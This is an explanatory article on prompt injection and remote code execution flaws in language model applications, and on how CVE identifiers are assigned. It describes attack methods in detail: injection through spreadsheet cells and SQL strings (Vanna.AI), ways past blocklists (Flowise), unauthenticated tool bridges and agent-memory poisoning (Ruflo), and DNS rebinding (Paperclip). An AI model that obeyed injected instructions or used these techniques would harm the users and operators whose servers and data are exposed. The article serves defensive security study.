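# Security Vulnerabilities in Language Model Applications and the Criteria for Giving Them CVE Identifiers

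## What are language model applications and vulnerability identifiers?

A language model application is software that builds prompts from outside input, sends them to a language model and uses the replies. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that summarise email. Like other software, these applications contain security flaws. Some flaws let an attacker change what the application's server does, and the worst let the attacker run their own code on it. A publicly disclosed flaw may receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, a public number such as CVE-2018-10055, which denotes a flaw in the machine learning library TensorFlow. Security teams use these numbers to decide what to repair. The numbering system began in 1999, long before language model applications existed, and it suits some of their flaws much better than others.

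### One request, from upload to answer

For example, a user might upload a sales spreadsheet to a service that answers questions about it, and ask which region grew fastest. The language model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open the file, query a database or write to a disk. Ordinary program code does those things, and its developer decides how much the model's replies can control what the code does. The table follows the request in order, showing where untrusted input (any data that someone outside the application's control can write) comes in and what the server then does.

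| Stage | Untrusted input | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Client (browser or app) | The question, the file, the file's name | Checks who is asking and stores the file |
| Server code | Every cell, heading, formula and comment in the file | Unpacks the file and reads its contents into memory |
| Retrieved documents | Any help page, old message or web page that outsiders can edit | Searches for passages that bear on the question |
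| Prompt assembly | Nothing new | Joins the developer's instructions, the question, sample rows and retrieved passages into one text |
| Model | Nothing new | Sends the prompt and waits for a reply |
| Output parser | The model's reply, which anything above may have shaped | Picks out the part to act on: a database query, a tool's name and settings, or a piece of program code |
| Tools | Whatever a tool brings back, such as a web page | Runs the query, calls the outside service or executes the code, then adds the result to a new prompt |
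| Reply | The model's final text | Passes it to the browser, which may turn it into links and images |

A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the receiving code should check them. Web developers have decades of practice checking data at the boundary between browser and server. The boundary between the model and the output parser is easier to miss, because the reply comes from a component the developer chose and often pays for. But the model can repeat or act on anything in the prompt, so the server has to treat its reply as untrusted too.

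Suppose the sales file came from a business partner, and a cell in row 4,000, which the user has never seen, contains an instruction to the model. The server copies the cell into the prompt along with the neighbouring cells. The model follows the instruction and outputs a well-formed request to call a tool, which the parser recognises. The tool then runs with the server's permissions, even though the person who wrote the cell never logged in or sent anything to the server.

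Many language model applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced for linking applications to outside tools and data. Each connected tool can add another opening where outside text comes in and another place where the server acts.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the application, and indirect when they are in material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example of indirect injection in a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the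 system approves it.

David C puts the fault for prompt injection in the application, where developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's reply as if a robust boundary had separated the two. This emphasis differs from calling prompt injection a kind of attack or a failing of models, and it matters for what follows because an application has a developer who can change it.

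A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse. The person who types it usually wants the content, and the server may only display it. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which works against the application's developer and its users. A single text can do both, for instance when an injected instruction asks for something the model would normally refuse.

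Remote code execution, by contrast, is an ability that an attacker gains. It lets them run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. The spreadsheet service comes close to offering this ability by design if it has the model write a short program to calculate the growth rates and then runs it. An attacker who controls the model's reply also controls the program, which runs with whatever access the server has unless the developer has isolated it.

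Older software had the same problem of data being treated as instructions, and engineers largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it. David C explains that parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database engine the user's text in a slot that it can never interpret as a command. Processors have an equivalent defence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points to the practice of marking each region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that bytes an attacker writes cannot run.

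A language model has no such slot. It receives the developer's instructions and the partner's spreadsheet as one sequence of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part or label it with a role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says these measures are useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

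Model makers can also train models to make this distinction. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes such training, describes the usual arrangement, in which the application wraps untrusted data in a separate message type and training teaches the model to take instructions only from the trusted prompt. Server code can guarantee that hostile text stays inside the wrapper, but an attacker can still write imitation markers or a fake model reply there, and whether these fool the model depends on what it has learned. Training therefore gives the model only a tendency to ignore instructions in untrusted data, and a low average failure rate offers little protection when the attacker chooses the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that a tendency is a weak defence because an attacker can run an optimiser, a program that automatically tries variations of a text until one gets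 through.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, convert instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not show how often attacks will succeed, and it might not apply to a different architecture. David C makes a weaker claim, without a proof, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

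Even a working separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can corrupt what a tool receives even when the model follows no outside instruction. If the spreadsheet lists a false bank account number and the user asks the service to prepare the payments, the model can pass the false number to the tool simply by copying the cell accurately.

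### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

Security writers distinguish four terms that news reports often confuse: weakness, vulnerability, exploit and incident. A weakness is a type of flaw, such as executing code from an untrusted source without isolating it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues these types. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular product. For example, version 2.3 of the spreadsheet service might execute the model's code with the server's full permissions. An exploit is a means of taking advantage of the vulnerability, here a specially prepared spreadsheet. An incident is an actual attack, such as someone using that spreadsheet to steal a company's customer list. A vulnerability can exist for years without an exploit, and many incidents require only a stolen password, not a software vulnerability.

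CVE identifiers are assigned to vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers, more broadly, any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy.

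*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a further level below the vulnerability, the individual computer that runs the vulnerable product. For example, buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, is a weakness, and a buffer overflow in a version of TensorFlow is a vulnerability. A security scan finds the individual computers, such as a company's server with that version installed.

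### What a CVE Record contains and who uses it

Each identifier has a CVE Record that describes the vulnerability. Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a record must name at least one affected or possibly affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry. If the cause is still unknown at publication, the authority can add it later. The record must also include a description in English and at least one public reference other than itself, and it should list the versions that contain a fix. A severity score is not required. Records can also cover services that run only on their supplier's machines, as many language model applications do, and these records carry a special tag.

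The record's main value is that it lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Much of the security industry relies on this in its routine work. A vulnerability scanner works out which software a machine runs and looks up the matching identifiers. Spring and colleagues give the example of a web server that reports its version as Apache 2.2.31, which a simple lookup matches to CVE-2017-9788. Patch teams then work through the scanner's list. A buyer can do the same lookup by product name before signing a contract.

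Government rules reinforce the habit. Spring and colleagues write that when US security regulations require civilian federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. A flaw without an identifier can be just as dangerous, but most of these routines miss it. Misconfigured file permissions, for example, rarely get an identifier.

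The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE Record and adds what the record may lack, chiefly a severity score and a structured list of affected products that scanners can match against. NIST used to aim to enrich every record this way, but it announced that from 15 April 2026 it would enrich only those that meet certain criteria and list the others as lowest priority (NIST, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026), one criterion is that the vulnerability appears in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the record already has one, which in many cases comes from the product's maker.

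### Who hands out the numbers

No central office examines every flaw. The CVE Program delegates the work through several layers:

- The CVE Board oversees the programme and sets its direction. A Secretariat, currently the American non-profit MITRE, supports the Board and maintains the infrastructure.
- Top-Level Roots report to the Board, and each manages a hierarchy of its own.
- Roots oversee groups of numbering authorities and settle questions of scope and refusal. Google and Red Hat are both Roots.
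- CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and publish the records, each within a stated scope.
- CNAs of Last Resort (CNA-LRs) assign identifiers where no other CNA covers the product or will act.

Authorized Data Publishers stand to one side of this chain. They can add risk scores, references or translations to records that CNAs have published.

Software makers, open-source foundations, research groups, national response teams and bug bounty companies serve as CNAs. Spring and colleagues put their number at about 120 in 2020, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has since counted 510. Many are suppliers, the programme's term for those who make or maintain a product. A supplier that is a CNA normally gets the first chance to decide whether a reported flaw in its own product should get a number, so the first decision often comes from a party with an interest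 in the outcome. The assignment rules provide other ways to seek a number if the supplier refuses.

The upper layers have fewer members, and some hold several roles. MITRE is Secretariat, Top-Level Root and CNA of Last Resort. CISA is also a Top-Level Root, and Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) describes CISA as the programme's sole sponsor. ENISA became a Root in November 2025. By August 2026 it had 20 CNAs under it, eight of them transferred from MITRE. Its tasks included recruiting and training CNAs and making sure they follow the rules. In December the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026), reported that ENISA had become the third Top-Level Root and the first outside the United States.

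### Defects and behaviour

A typical CVE Record lists a product, a range of affected versions and sometimes a version that fixes the defect. Some of what can go wrong in the spreadsheet service fits this format. If the server executes the model's code with full permissions, the developer can isolate that step and release version 2.4, and the record can list 2.3 as affected. The model's tendency to follow the sentence in row 4,000 does not fit, because no particular version of the service introduced it, other applications built on the same model share it to some degree, and more training makes it rarer but does not eliminate it.

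Spring and colleagues examined an early form of this problem. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the paper's authors worked, had published a note warning that attackers can force arbitrary wrong answers from any machine learning classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. The paper went through the CVE rules of the time clause by clause and concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve an identifier. Several of the authors and analysts still thought it belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no supplier to notify, and nobody knew a secure way to train with it. The paper foresaw that organisations might learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but have no patch to apply, though they could still restrict those systems or stop using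 them.

David C's advice on prompt injection is similar. He recommends that developers limit what the model's output can trigger, watch for failed attempts, and accept that some risk will remain. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong component. This advice is practical for application designers, but it doesn't give a numbering authority a fixed version to record. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability doesn't settle whether prompt injection qualifies for an identifier either, because the definition includes the word "behaviors".

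## How does a prompt become code running on the server?

Prompt injection is most dangerous in applications that run code written by the model. Developers build these applications because a language model is unreliable at tasks such as adding up thousands of spreadsheet rows, but can write a short program that does the sum exactly. The application has the model write the program, then passes it to an interpreter, which is software that reads and runs program text.

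Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, describe how a typical application of this kind handles a question (RCE stands for remote code execution):

1. The user types a question into a web page, which sends it to the server.
2. The server inserts the question into a prompt template. The template tells the model to reply with code that answers the question.
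3. The model returns some code.
4. The server passes the code to an interpreter, which runs it.
5. The server sends the result back to the web page.

The user's question is part of the prompt and the prompt determines the code, so a user can shape the program without contacting the model directly or submitting any code. The program runs with the server's privileges, which usually include reading the application's files and stored passwords, opening network connections and starting other programs. An attacker can gain these privileges with a sentence of ordinary English. Liu and colleagues point out that even people with little knowledge of computer security can carry out the attack.

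According to Liu and colleagues, the attack depends on two conditions: developers cannot reliably control what a model writes, and the application executes what it writes without adequate checks or isolation. Training can weaken the first condition but not remove it. The second comes from a line in the application's code that developers can change, so a CVE Record can list the versions that contain it.

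### From a question to a chart in Vanna.AI

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in plain language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) traces how a question to Vanna could become code running on the server. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, first looked for a way to make the library run hostile database queries, then found a more serious problem in the feature that draws charts.

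Vanna prompts a model twice for each question. It first asks for a query in SQL, the standard database language. Vanna runs the query and gets a table of results, which it then charts by default. The right chart depends on the data, so Vanna has no fixed code for drawing it and instead asks the model for Python code that uses the charting library Plotly. This second prompt includes the user's question, the SQL query, and the names and types of the table's columns. Vanna extracts the code from the reply, passes it through a clean-up function, and runs it with exec, a built-in Python function that runs any text it receives as a program.

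Vanna's call to exec gives the code the table of results and two parts of Plotly, which is about all that a chart needs. But the call also passes the library's own global names, and nothing prevents the code from importing Python's standard modules for handling files and starting programs.

JFrog's first attempt to exploit this failed. The researchers typed a question telling the model to disregard its instructions and laugh, and it did. But the library then tried to run the reply as a database query, and the database returned a syntax error before the process reached the chart step. The first reply therefore had to be valid SQL. This requirement was easy to meet, because a valid query can contain any sentence as quoted text. The researchers had the model produce a query with an instruction inside the quoted text. The database accepted the query, the library copied it into the second prompt,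 and the model added the researchers' line of Python to the top of the chart code. In the demonstration the line listed the files in the current directory, but it could have been any Python code.

How much an attacker gains from this depends on where Vanna is running. JFrog lists several ways to deploy it, including notebooks (documents in which analysts run Python), web servers and Slack bots. An analyst who uses Vanna in a notebook on their own laptop can already run Python there, so they gain nothing by asking a hostile question. If a company connects the same library to a Slack bot, anyone who can message the bot may be able to run code on the company's server. Unlike the notebook, the Slack bot has a trust boundary between the person asking the question and the machine running Vanna.

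JFrog calls cases like this "integrated prompt injection", where the application connects the model's reply to a component that can take actions. If the reply is only text for someone to read, JFrog calls the injection "isolated". A chatbot that only displays its answers would have responded to the same hostile question by showing a line of Python without running it.

The flaw has two CVE identifiers. JFrog's report became CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu, first author of the study by Liu and colleagues, found the flaw independently and reported it through the bug bounty platform Huntr. That report became CVE-2024-5826 after JFrog's identifier was public. Anyone who measures the security of these libraries by counting identifiers will therefore count this flaw twice.

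Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a hardening guide that tells users how to prevent similar attacks, but the guide only protects companies that follow it.

### LLMSmith's search for the same flaw

Many other libraries had the same design. Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to look for this design, and they describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. They focused on frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which supply ready-made parts for language model applications. An application built on a framework can inherit the framework's flaws, often without its developer knowing that the application executes code at all.

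LLMSmith looks for vulnerable framework functions. Under the paper's definition, a function is vulnerable if it takes input I from a user, involves a language model, and eventually executes code C that comes either from the model's reply M(I) or directly from I.

The search uses static analysis, examining a program's source code without running it. LLMSmith starts from the functions that application developers use and follows their calls through the framework's files to see whether any chain ends at a hazardous function such as exec. In an example from LangChain given by Liu and colleagues, the developer writes only one call, to a function for answering questions about a CSV file (a spreadsheet saved as plain text). That function calls another one for pandas, Python's usual library for working with tables. The second function sets up an agent with a Python tool, and the tool runs the model's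 code with exec.

LLMSmith extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. Seven of them (13.7%) were false positives. Liu and colleagues report that LLMSmith was considerably faster and more accurate at this task than PyCG, an existing tool for analysing Python programs. They then tested on their own machines whether the flaws were exploitable.

The researchers next attacked real applications. To find them, they searched public code repositories for applications that used the vulnerable functions and collected the web addresses where the applications were running. They also searched app markets, where source code was not available, for similar products using keywords from the applications' descriptions.

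LLMSmith tests each application with a series of prompts, choosing each step based on the previous response. Testing is difficult because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time or refuse a request that looks malicious. It may also make up a plausible output for a program that never ran, so LLMSmith runs a hallucination test to check whether the application really executes code. If a protection seems to be blocking the attack, LLMSmith tries techniques for escaping it.

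The final version of the paper, from the ACM CCS security conference in October 2024, has these totals. The first preprint gave different ones.

| What Liu and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Frameworks examined | 11 |
| Vulnerabilities found in them | 20 (19 allowing remote code execution, 1 allowing an attacker to read and write files) |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed by the frameworks' developers | 17 |
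| Vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers | 13 |
| Applications tested | 51 |
| Applications successfully attacked | 17 (16 through remote code execution, 1 through SQL injection) |

The attacks worked on a third of the applications, but that fraction can't be generalized to all language model applications, because the researchers picked ones that seemed likely to be vulnerable. A failed attack also doesn't prove that an application was safe. The server may have isolated the code properly, or the model may just have refused on that attempt. The figures do show that the flaws in the frameworks were exploitable in products people were using, and that at least four flaws had no CVE identifier even though the developers had confirmed them.

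Liu and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers and left the applications' names out of the paper. To find out how much damage an attacker could do, they installed copies of vulnerable applications on their own machines. They could tamper with the answers an application gave its users and steal the users' data, and they found that an attacker might be able to take over the whole system.

### The Flowise CSV agent

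In 2026 researchers found the same flaw in Flowise, an open-source tool for building language model applications by connecting boxes on a screen. One box, the CSV agent, answered questions about a CSV file, much like the LangChain function that Liu and colleagues had analysed. Flowise's developers knew that running the model's code was risky and had added two defences, so the case is evidence of how well those defences work.

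When a question arrived, the CSV agent extracted the column names and types from the file and put them in a prompt with the question. The model replied with Python code that used pandas. The server checked the code against a list of forbidden patterns and, if it found no match, ran the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript programs. The prompt never included the file's rows, so an instruction hidden in a row would not have reached the model, although one in a column heading would have. Researchers reported a simpler attack through the question itself, which anyone able to reach the application could send without logging in.

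Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to suppliers, reported two versions of the flaw. Its *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) dates the first report to 26 February. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) reproduces the technical details, including Flowise's prompt. One paragraph of the prompt instructed the model to write only pandas and numpy operations (numpy is a numerical library), listed several forbidden functions, and included a warning that the server would reject code containing them. The user's question came a line later, and an attacker could use it to get the model to break the rules.

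The list of forbidden patterns was supposed to catch any forbidden code the model still wrote. One pattern was meant to block every library except pandas and numpy, but it missed code that loaded a forbidden library together with a permitted one. Flowise fixed this in version 3.1.0.

The fix did not change the basic design. The Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the programme reported the flaw again on 23 April, two days after GitLab's entry for the first one. It published the advisory for this second flaw, CVE-2026-70477, on 9 September. The full text, reproduced in Corgea's *Flowise*, describes tests on version 3.1.1. The researcher, Dre Cura, demonstrated eight ways to get code past the list.

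Such a list is hard to get right because it searches the text of a program before the program runs. Python can assemble the name of a function while it is running, so a forbidden word need not appear in the text. The list can also fail because Python processes the same text differently. Rapid7 describes another flaw in the Flowise list, CVE-2026-70470, which relied on look-alike characters, such as the bold letters that computers store separately for use in mathematics. The patterns did not match words containing these characters, but Python converts them to ordinary letters before it runs the code.

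The list omitted some dangerous operations in pandas, which the CSV agent had to allow. Rapid7 reports in its entry for CVE-2026-73484 that the list did not block ordinary pandas functions for saving a table, which an attacker could use to write files on the server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73487* (2026), attackers could use a pandas function for loading data to send the user's dataset elsewhere or to contact services on the company's internal network. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026) describes another permitted function that can run code when it loads a hostile file. Better pattern matching would not have prevented any of this. The developers would have needed to review every pandas function for ways an attacker might use it.

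When the server rejected code, it also returned the reason, so an attacker could find out which rule to get around. The advisory for CVE-2026-70477 notes that an attack might take several tries because models do not always give the same reply, but an attacker can automate the retries.

An attacker with a Flowise account could run code on the Flowise server without manipulating a model. Flowise let users choose which model server an application would contact, so the attacker could enter the address of their own server, which would answer every request with hostile code. Flowise would then check and run that code exactly as if a model had written it. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this version of the attack, which is strong evidence that the defect was in Flowise and not in the models it used.

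The public entries for CVE-2026-70477 differ on which versions are affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), dated 4 August, lists the flaw as critical and present in versions before 3.1.3. The CVE Record, MITRE's *Flowise* (2026), has the same description, but its field for affected versions covers only those below 3.1.2. A scanner that relied on this field would treat version 3.1.2 as safe.

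Security companies also disagree about what the fix was. Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477*, which is labeled as AI-generated, states that version 3.1.3 removed the CSV agent, along with Pyodide, the list of patterns and a similar agent for the Airtable database service. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* states that Flowise kept the agent and rewrote the check to reject any code that loads a library. Both cite the same source code change. Wiz's account fits the other evidence better. The entries for the flaws involving ordinary pandas functions also give 3.1.3 as the first safe version, and a ban on loading libraries would not have stopped those attacks, because Flowise loaded pandas itself before running the model's code. However, the release may have included several separate fixes.

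Flowise had shut down by the time the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory. Flowise (2026) had announced that it would freeze new code from 27 July and end all support on 31 August. It explained that developers were increasingly turning to coding agents such as Claude Code, which also run code written by a model, for complex tasks. The source code is still available for others to maintain, but the original team will not fix any further flaws.

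### What each remedy leaves exposed

Instructions in the system prompt are the easiest remedy to apply, but also the weakest. They may reduce accidents, such as a model deleting a file as a shortcut to finishing a task. But if an attacker gets the model to ignore them, they do nothing to limit the damage. JFrog advises developers not to rely on them for defence. Screening users' questions for attacks has a similar weakness because, as Liu and colleagues observe, many different prompts can lead a model to write the same code.

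A blocklist like the one in Flowise applies to the code itself, so it does not depend on the model following instructions. It will stop careless attacks, but an attacker can get past it with any dangerous program the developer did not anticipate.

A restricted interpreter instead allows only the operations on an approved list. For the sales spreadsheet, the list might include selecting columns, filtering rows and calculating sums and averages. The interpreter couldn't open a file or contact another computer, however the attacker wrote the request. The developer still has to choose the operations carefully, because a single approved function that can load data from a web address would let an attacker send data out. Users also can't run any analysis that the list doesn't cover.

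In a web browser, the browser limits what Pyodide can do. Flowise ran it on a server under Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, where those limits don't apply. Pyodide includes a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript features, and under Node.js those features include reading files and running operating system commands. NVD describes a related flaw in which the attacker used this bridge without a model. Flowise never checked the CSV agent's Python start-up code against its list of forbidden patterns. A user with permission to edit an application could insert commands into that code through the agent's file setting, and the server would run them the next time anyone sent a question.

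The server can limit the harm the code does by running it in a sandbox, a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, that holds only the data needed for the task. With Vanna, the server could run the database query itself, copy the resulting table into the sandbox and take back a finished image of the chart, so the database password would stay outside. If an attacker then used JFrog's technique to list the files, the list would contain nothing of value. Cutting off the sandbox's network access matters as much as keeping passwords out of it, because otherwise the attacker's code could send the table to another computer or probe the company's internal systems.

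An attacker can still do some harm inside a good sandbox. The attacker's code can read the data it is given and falsify the result, so that the chart shows the wrong region growing fastest. It can use up processing time unless the developer sets a limit. If the server reuses a sandbox for several customers, one customer's code might find files left by another. The server also has to treat the sandbox's output as untrusted, since hostile code might return a web page containing a script instead of an image. Sandboxes also occasionally have vulnerabilities that let code escape.

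A sandbox doesn't help with the SQL query, which has to run on the real database to be useful. The main protection there is a database account that can only read the tables the application needs. Liu and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had proposed this kind of restriction, as well as automatic rewriting of the model's queries. Without a restricted account, an attacker may be able to read or delete other people's records without running any Python.

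Despite these advantages, many frameworks ran the model's code without a sandbox. Liu and colleagues suggest that traditional sandboxes are too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits could break some of a framework's features. Neither drawback makes it safer to run the code without a sandbox. A library's author also has little control over the machines on which other people install it, which may be why Vanna's maintainer published a guide for users.

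The surest remedy is to stop running code from the model. For charts, the application could offer a fixed set of types and have the model return only a type and two column names. The server would check that the type was on its list and that the columns existed, then draw the chart with its own code. An attacker could still cause a misleading chart but could not run a program through this feature. Users would lose the unusual charts that only custom code can draw. This kind of restriction is workable for many applications but not for a coding agent, because running the code it writes is a large part of its function.

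Removing the interpreter also does not prevent prompt injection. The model's reply still determines which columns the server reads and, in an application with more tools, which files it opens or which messages it sends.

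## Which flaws lie in the ordinary server code around the model?

An attacker can often take over a language model application without involving the model. The server around the model accepts web requests, saves conversations and loads files, and its developers make the same mistakes as developers of other servers. They forget to check who is sending a request, rebuild program objects from untrusted data, or let a decoder write past the end of its allocated memory. But this server may hold keys to paid model services, users' conversations with a model, and stored memories that agents will use in later work.

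### Langflow's code checker

Langflow, like Flowise, is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box runs Python code that users can edit. Langflow had an endpoint (an address on the server that accepts requests from other programs) that checked whether submitted code was valid. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, found within minutes of opening the source code that the endpoint required no login. The endpoint also used exec, the Python function that Vanna used to run its chart code.

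The endpoint did not run everything it received. It worked as follows:

1. The server parsed the submitted text and picked out the import statements and function definitions.
2. It tested each import by loading the library. An attacker could only exploit this by first placing a file of their own on the server, and Sunkavally found no way to do that.
3. It tested each function definition by compiling it and passing it to exec.

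The third step is unsafe even though defining a function in Python does not run the instructions inside it. A definition can have a decorator, a line above the function that wraps it in extra behaviour, such as a login check. Python evaluates the decorator as soon as it reaches the definition, and the decorator can contain any expression, including one that starts another program. Another researcher later achieved the same result with default arguments, the values a function uses when its caller doesn't supply any. Python also evaluates these when it reaches the definition.

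The server therefore ran the attacker's code while checking it, even though it never called the function. The attacker could see the code's output by putting it in an error message, which the endpoint returned. Sunkavally used this method to read the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These variables included the username and password of Langflow's most privileged account.

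Langflow fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login for the endpoint. Logged-in users can still run code through the checker, but this gives them little extra power because Langflow lets them all run Python on the server by design. The flaw was that people without accounts could run code too. Sunkavally calls several earlier CVE identifiers for Langflow questionable because exploiting the flaws they cover seems to require an account or a server whose operator has turned off logins.

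Sunkavally's employer, the security company Horizon3.ai, reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and the developers merged a fix 11 days later. Horizon3.ai asked MITRE for a CVE identifier on 10 March. It still had none by 2 April, when it asked another numbering authority, VulnCheck. VulnCheck assigned one the next day. Its record appeared on 7 April, and a third party published an exploit two days later. More than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet at the time.

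CISA rates exploitation of the flaw as "active" and notes that attackers can automate it, according to the assessment reproduced in GCVE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025). CISA also lists the flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### Ruflo's tool bridge

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, coordinates groups of agents for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The agents use a component called the MCP bridge, which receives a tool's name and settings and runs the tool. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that the security company Noma counted 233 tools behind the bridge. These tools could run operating system commands, query databases, manage agents and store memories.

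In normal use, an agent's model chooses the tool. But the bridge didn't check who was sending a request, so an attacker could run a command with a single web request that named the command-running tool directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) traces the problem to the default deployment, which exposed the bridge without authentication. The configuration file supplied with Ruflo opened the bridge on all of the machine's network connections, so any computer that could reach the machine could use it.

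The commands ran in a container, a package that separates a program from the rest of the machine. The container gave the victim little protection because the keys for model providers were available inside it. An attacker could use these keys to run their own agents at the victim's expense. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could also steal stored conversations.

The attacker could also write to AgentDB, the store of learned patterns that shapes agents' later answers. For example, the attacker might plant an entry that lists an insecure way of handling passwords as one that had worked well before. Agents could then recommend it to every user of the installation, with no further action by the attacker.

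Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026. According to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026), Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours that locked down the default configuration. But updating the program doesn't remove false entries already in its memory. A vulnerability scanner would detect version 3.16.3 and report the server as safe while its agents continued to follow the attacker's advice.

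Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* describes the usual response to remote code execution as isolating and patching the system, replacing exposed passwords and keys, investigating the machine and rebuilding where necessary. With Ruflo, someone also has to audit the agents' memory. This is harder than looking for a hostile program, because a planted memory may be an ordinary sentence of bad advice.

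CISA had recorded no exploitation of the Ruflo flaw as of 9 July, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026). That assessment came nine days after Noma's disclosure and does not cover later attacks.

GitHub's *MCP Connect has unauthenticated remote OS command execution via /bridge endpoint* (2026) describes the same mistake as Ruflo's in another bridge. Anyone on the network could use the bridge to run commands unless the operator had set access tokens, and the default installation left them unset.

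### Three flaws in Paperclip

Paperclip manages teams of agents, which it groups into "companies". Each agent has an adapter that connects it to the place where it works. One of these, the process adapter, is designed to run an operator's chosen command on the server, so the server's security depends on who can create and wake an agent.

Layani, in *Breaking the Paperclip*, a report that the security company Oasis published in August 2026, describes three flaws. The first, CVE-2026-41679, let a stranger create and wake an agent on a server that required users to log in:

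1. The attacker registered an account. Paperclip allowed this by default and did not verify email addresses.
2. The attacker requested a long-lasting key for Paperclip's command-line program. Someone had to approve the request, but Paperclip let the person who made it approve it.
3. The attacker used the key to import a company from a file that defined an agent and its command.
4. The attacker woke the agent, and the server ran the command.

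Paperclip's developers had allowed only administrators to create companies, but had not restricted who could import new ones. Layani attributes this to the developers treating an import as a data transfer, when the file could install something that runs. The command ran with the Paperclip server's permissions, which could include access to source code, stored passwords and the secrets given to agents.

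Version 2026.416.0 applies the same administrator check to both operations. The CVE Record appeared on 23 April, more than three months before the Oasis report. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) shows that CISA knew of a demonstration exploit that day but had recorded no attacks.

A second flaw affected Paperclip's local mode, in which a developer runs it on their own computer. In this mode, Paperclip accepts connections only through the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself, and gives every request administrator rights. This is unsafe because the developer's web browser can also use that address, and it runs scripts from whatever sites the developer visits.

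Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's responses, and they tell sites apart partly by name. An attacker can get around this with DNS rebinding, by setting up a domain name that points both to their own server and to the loopback address. The browser loads a page from the attacker's server, which then stops responding. When the page's script sends another request, the browser tries the loopback address and reaches Paperclip. The name has not changed, so the browser lets the script read the response. The script can then import an agent and wake it, which runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

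The rebound requests still carry the attacker's domain name, so Paperclip fixed the flaw by rejecting requests with an unexpected domain name. Its developers also restricted which adapters some imports can use and required approval for some imported agents. GitLab (2025) describes a similar browser attack on Docker's MCP Gateway, although the gateway's default mode was safe because it didn't listen for network connections.

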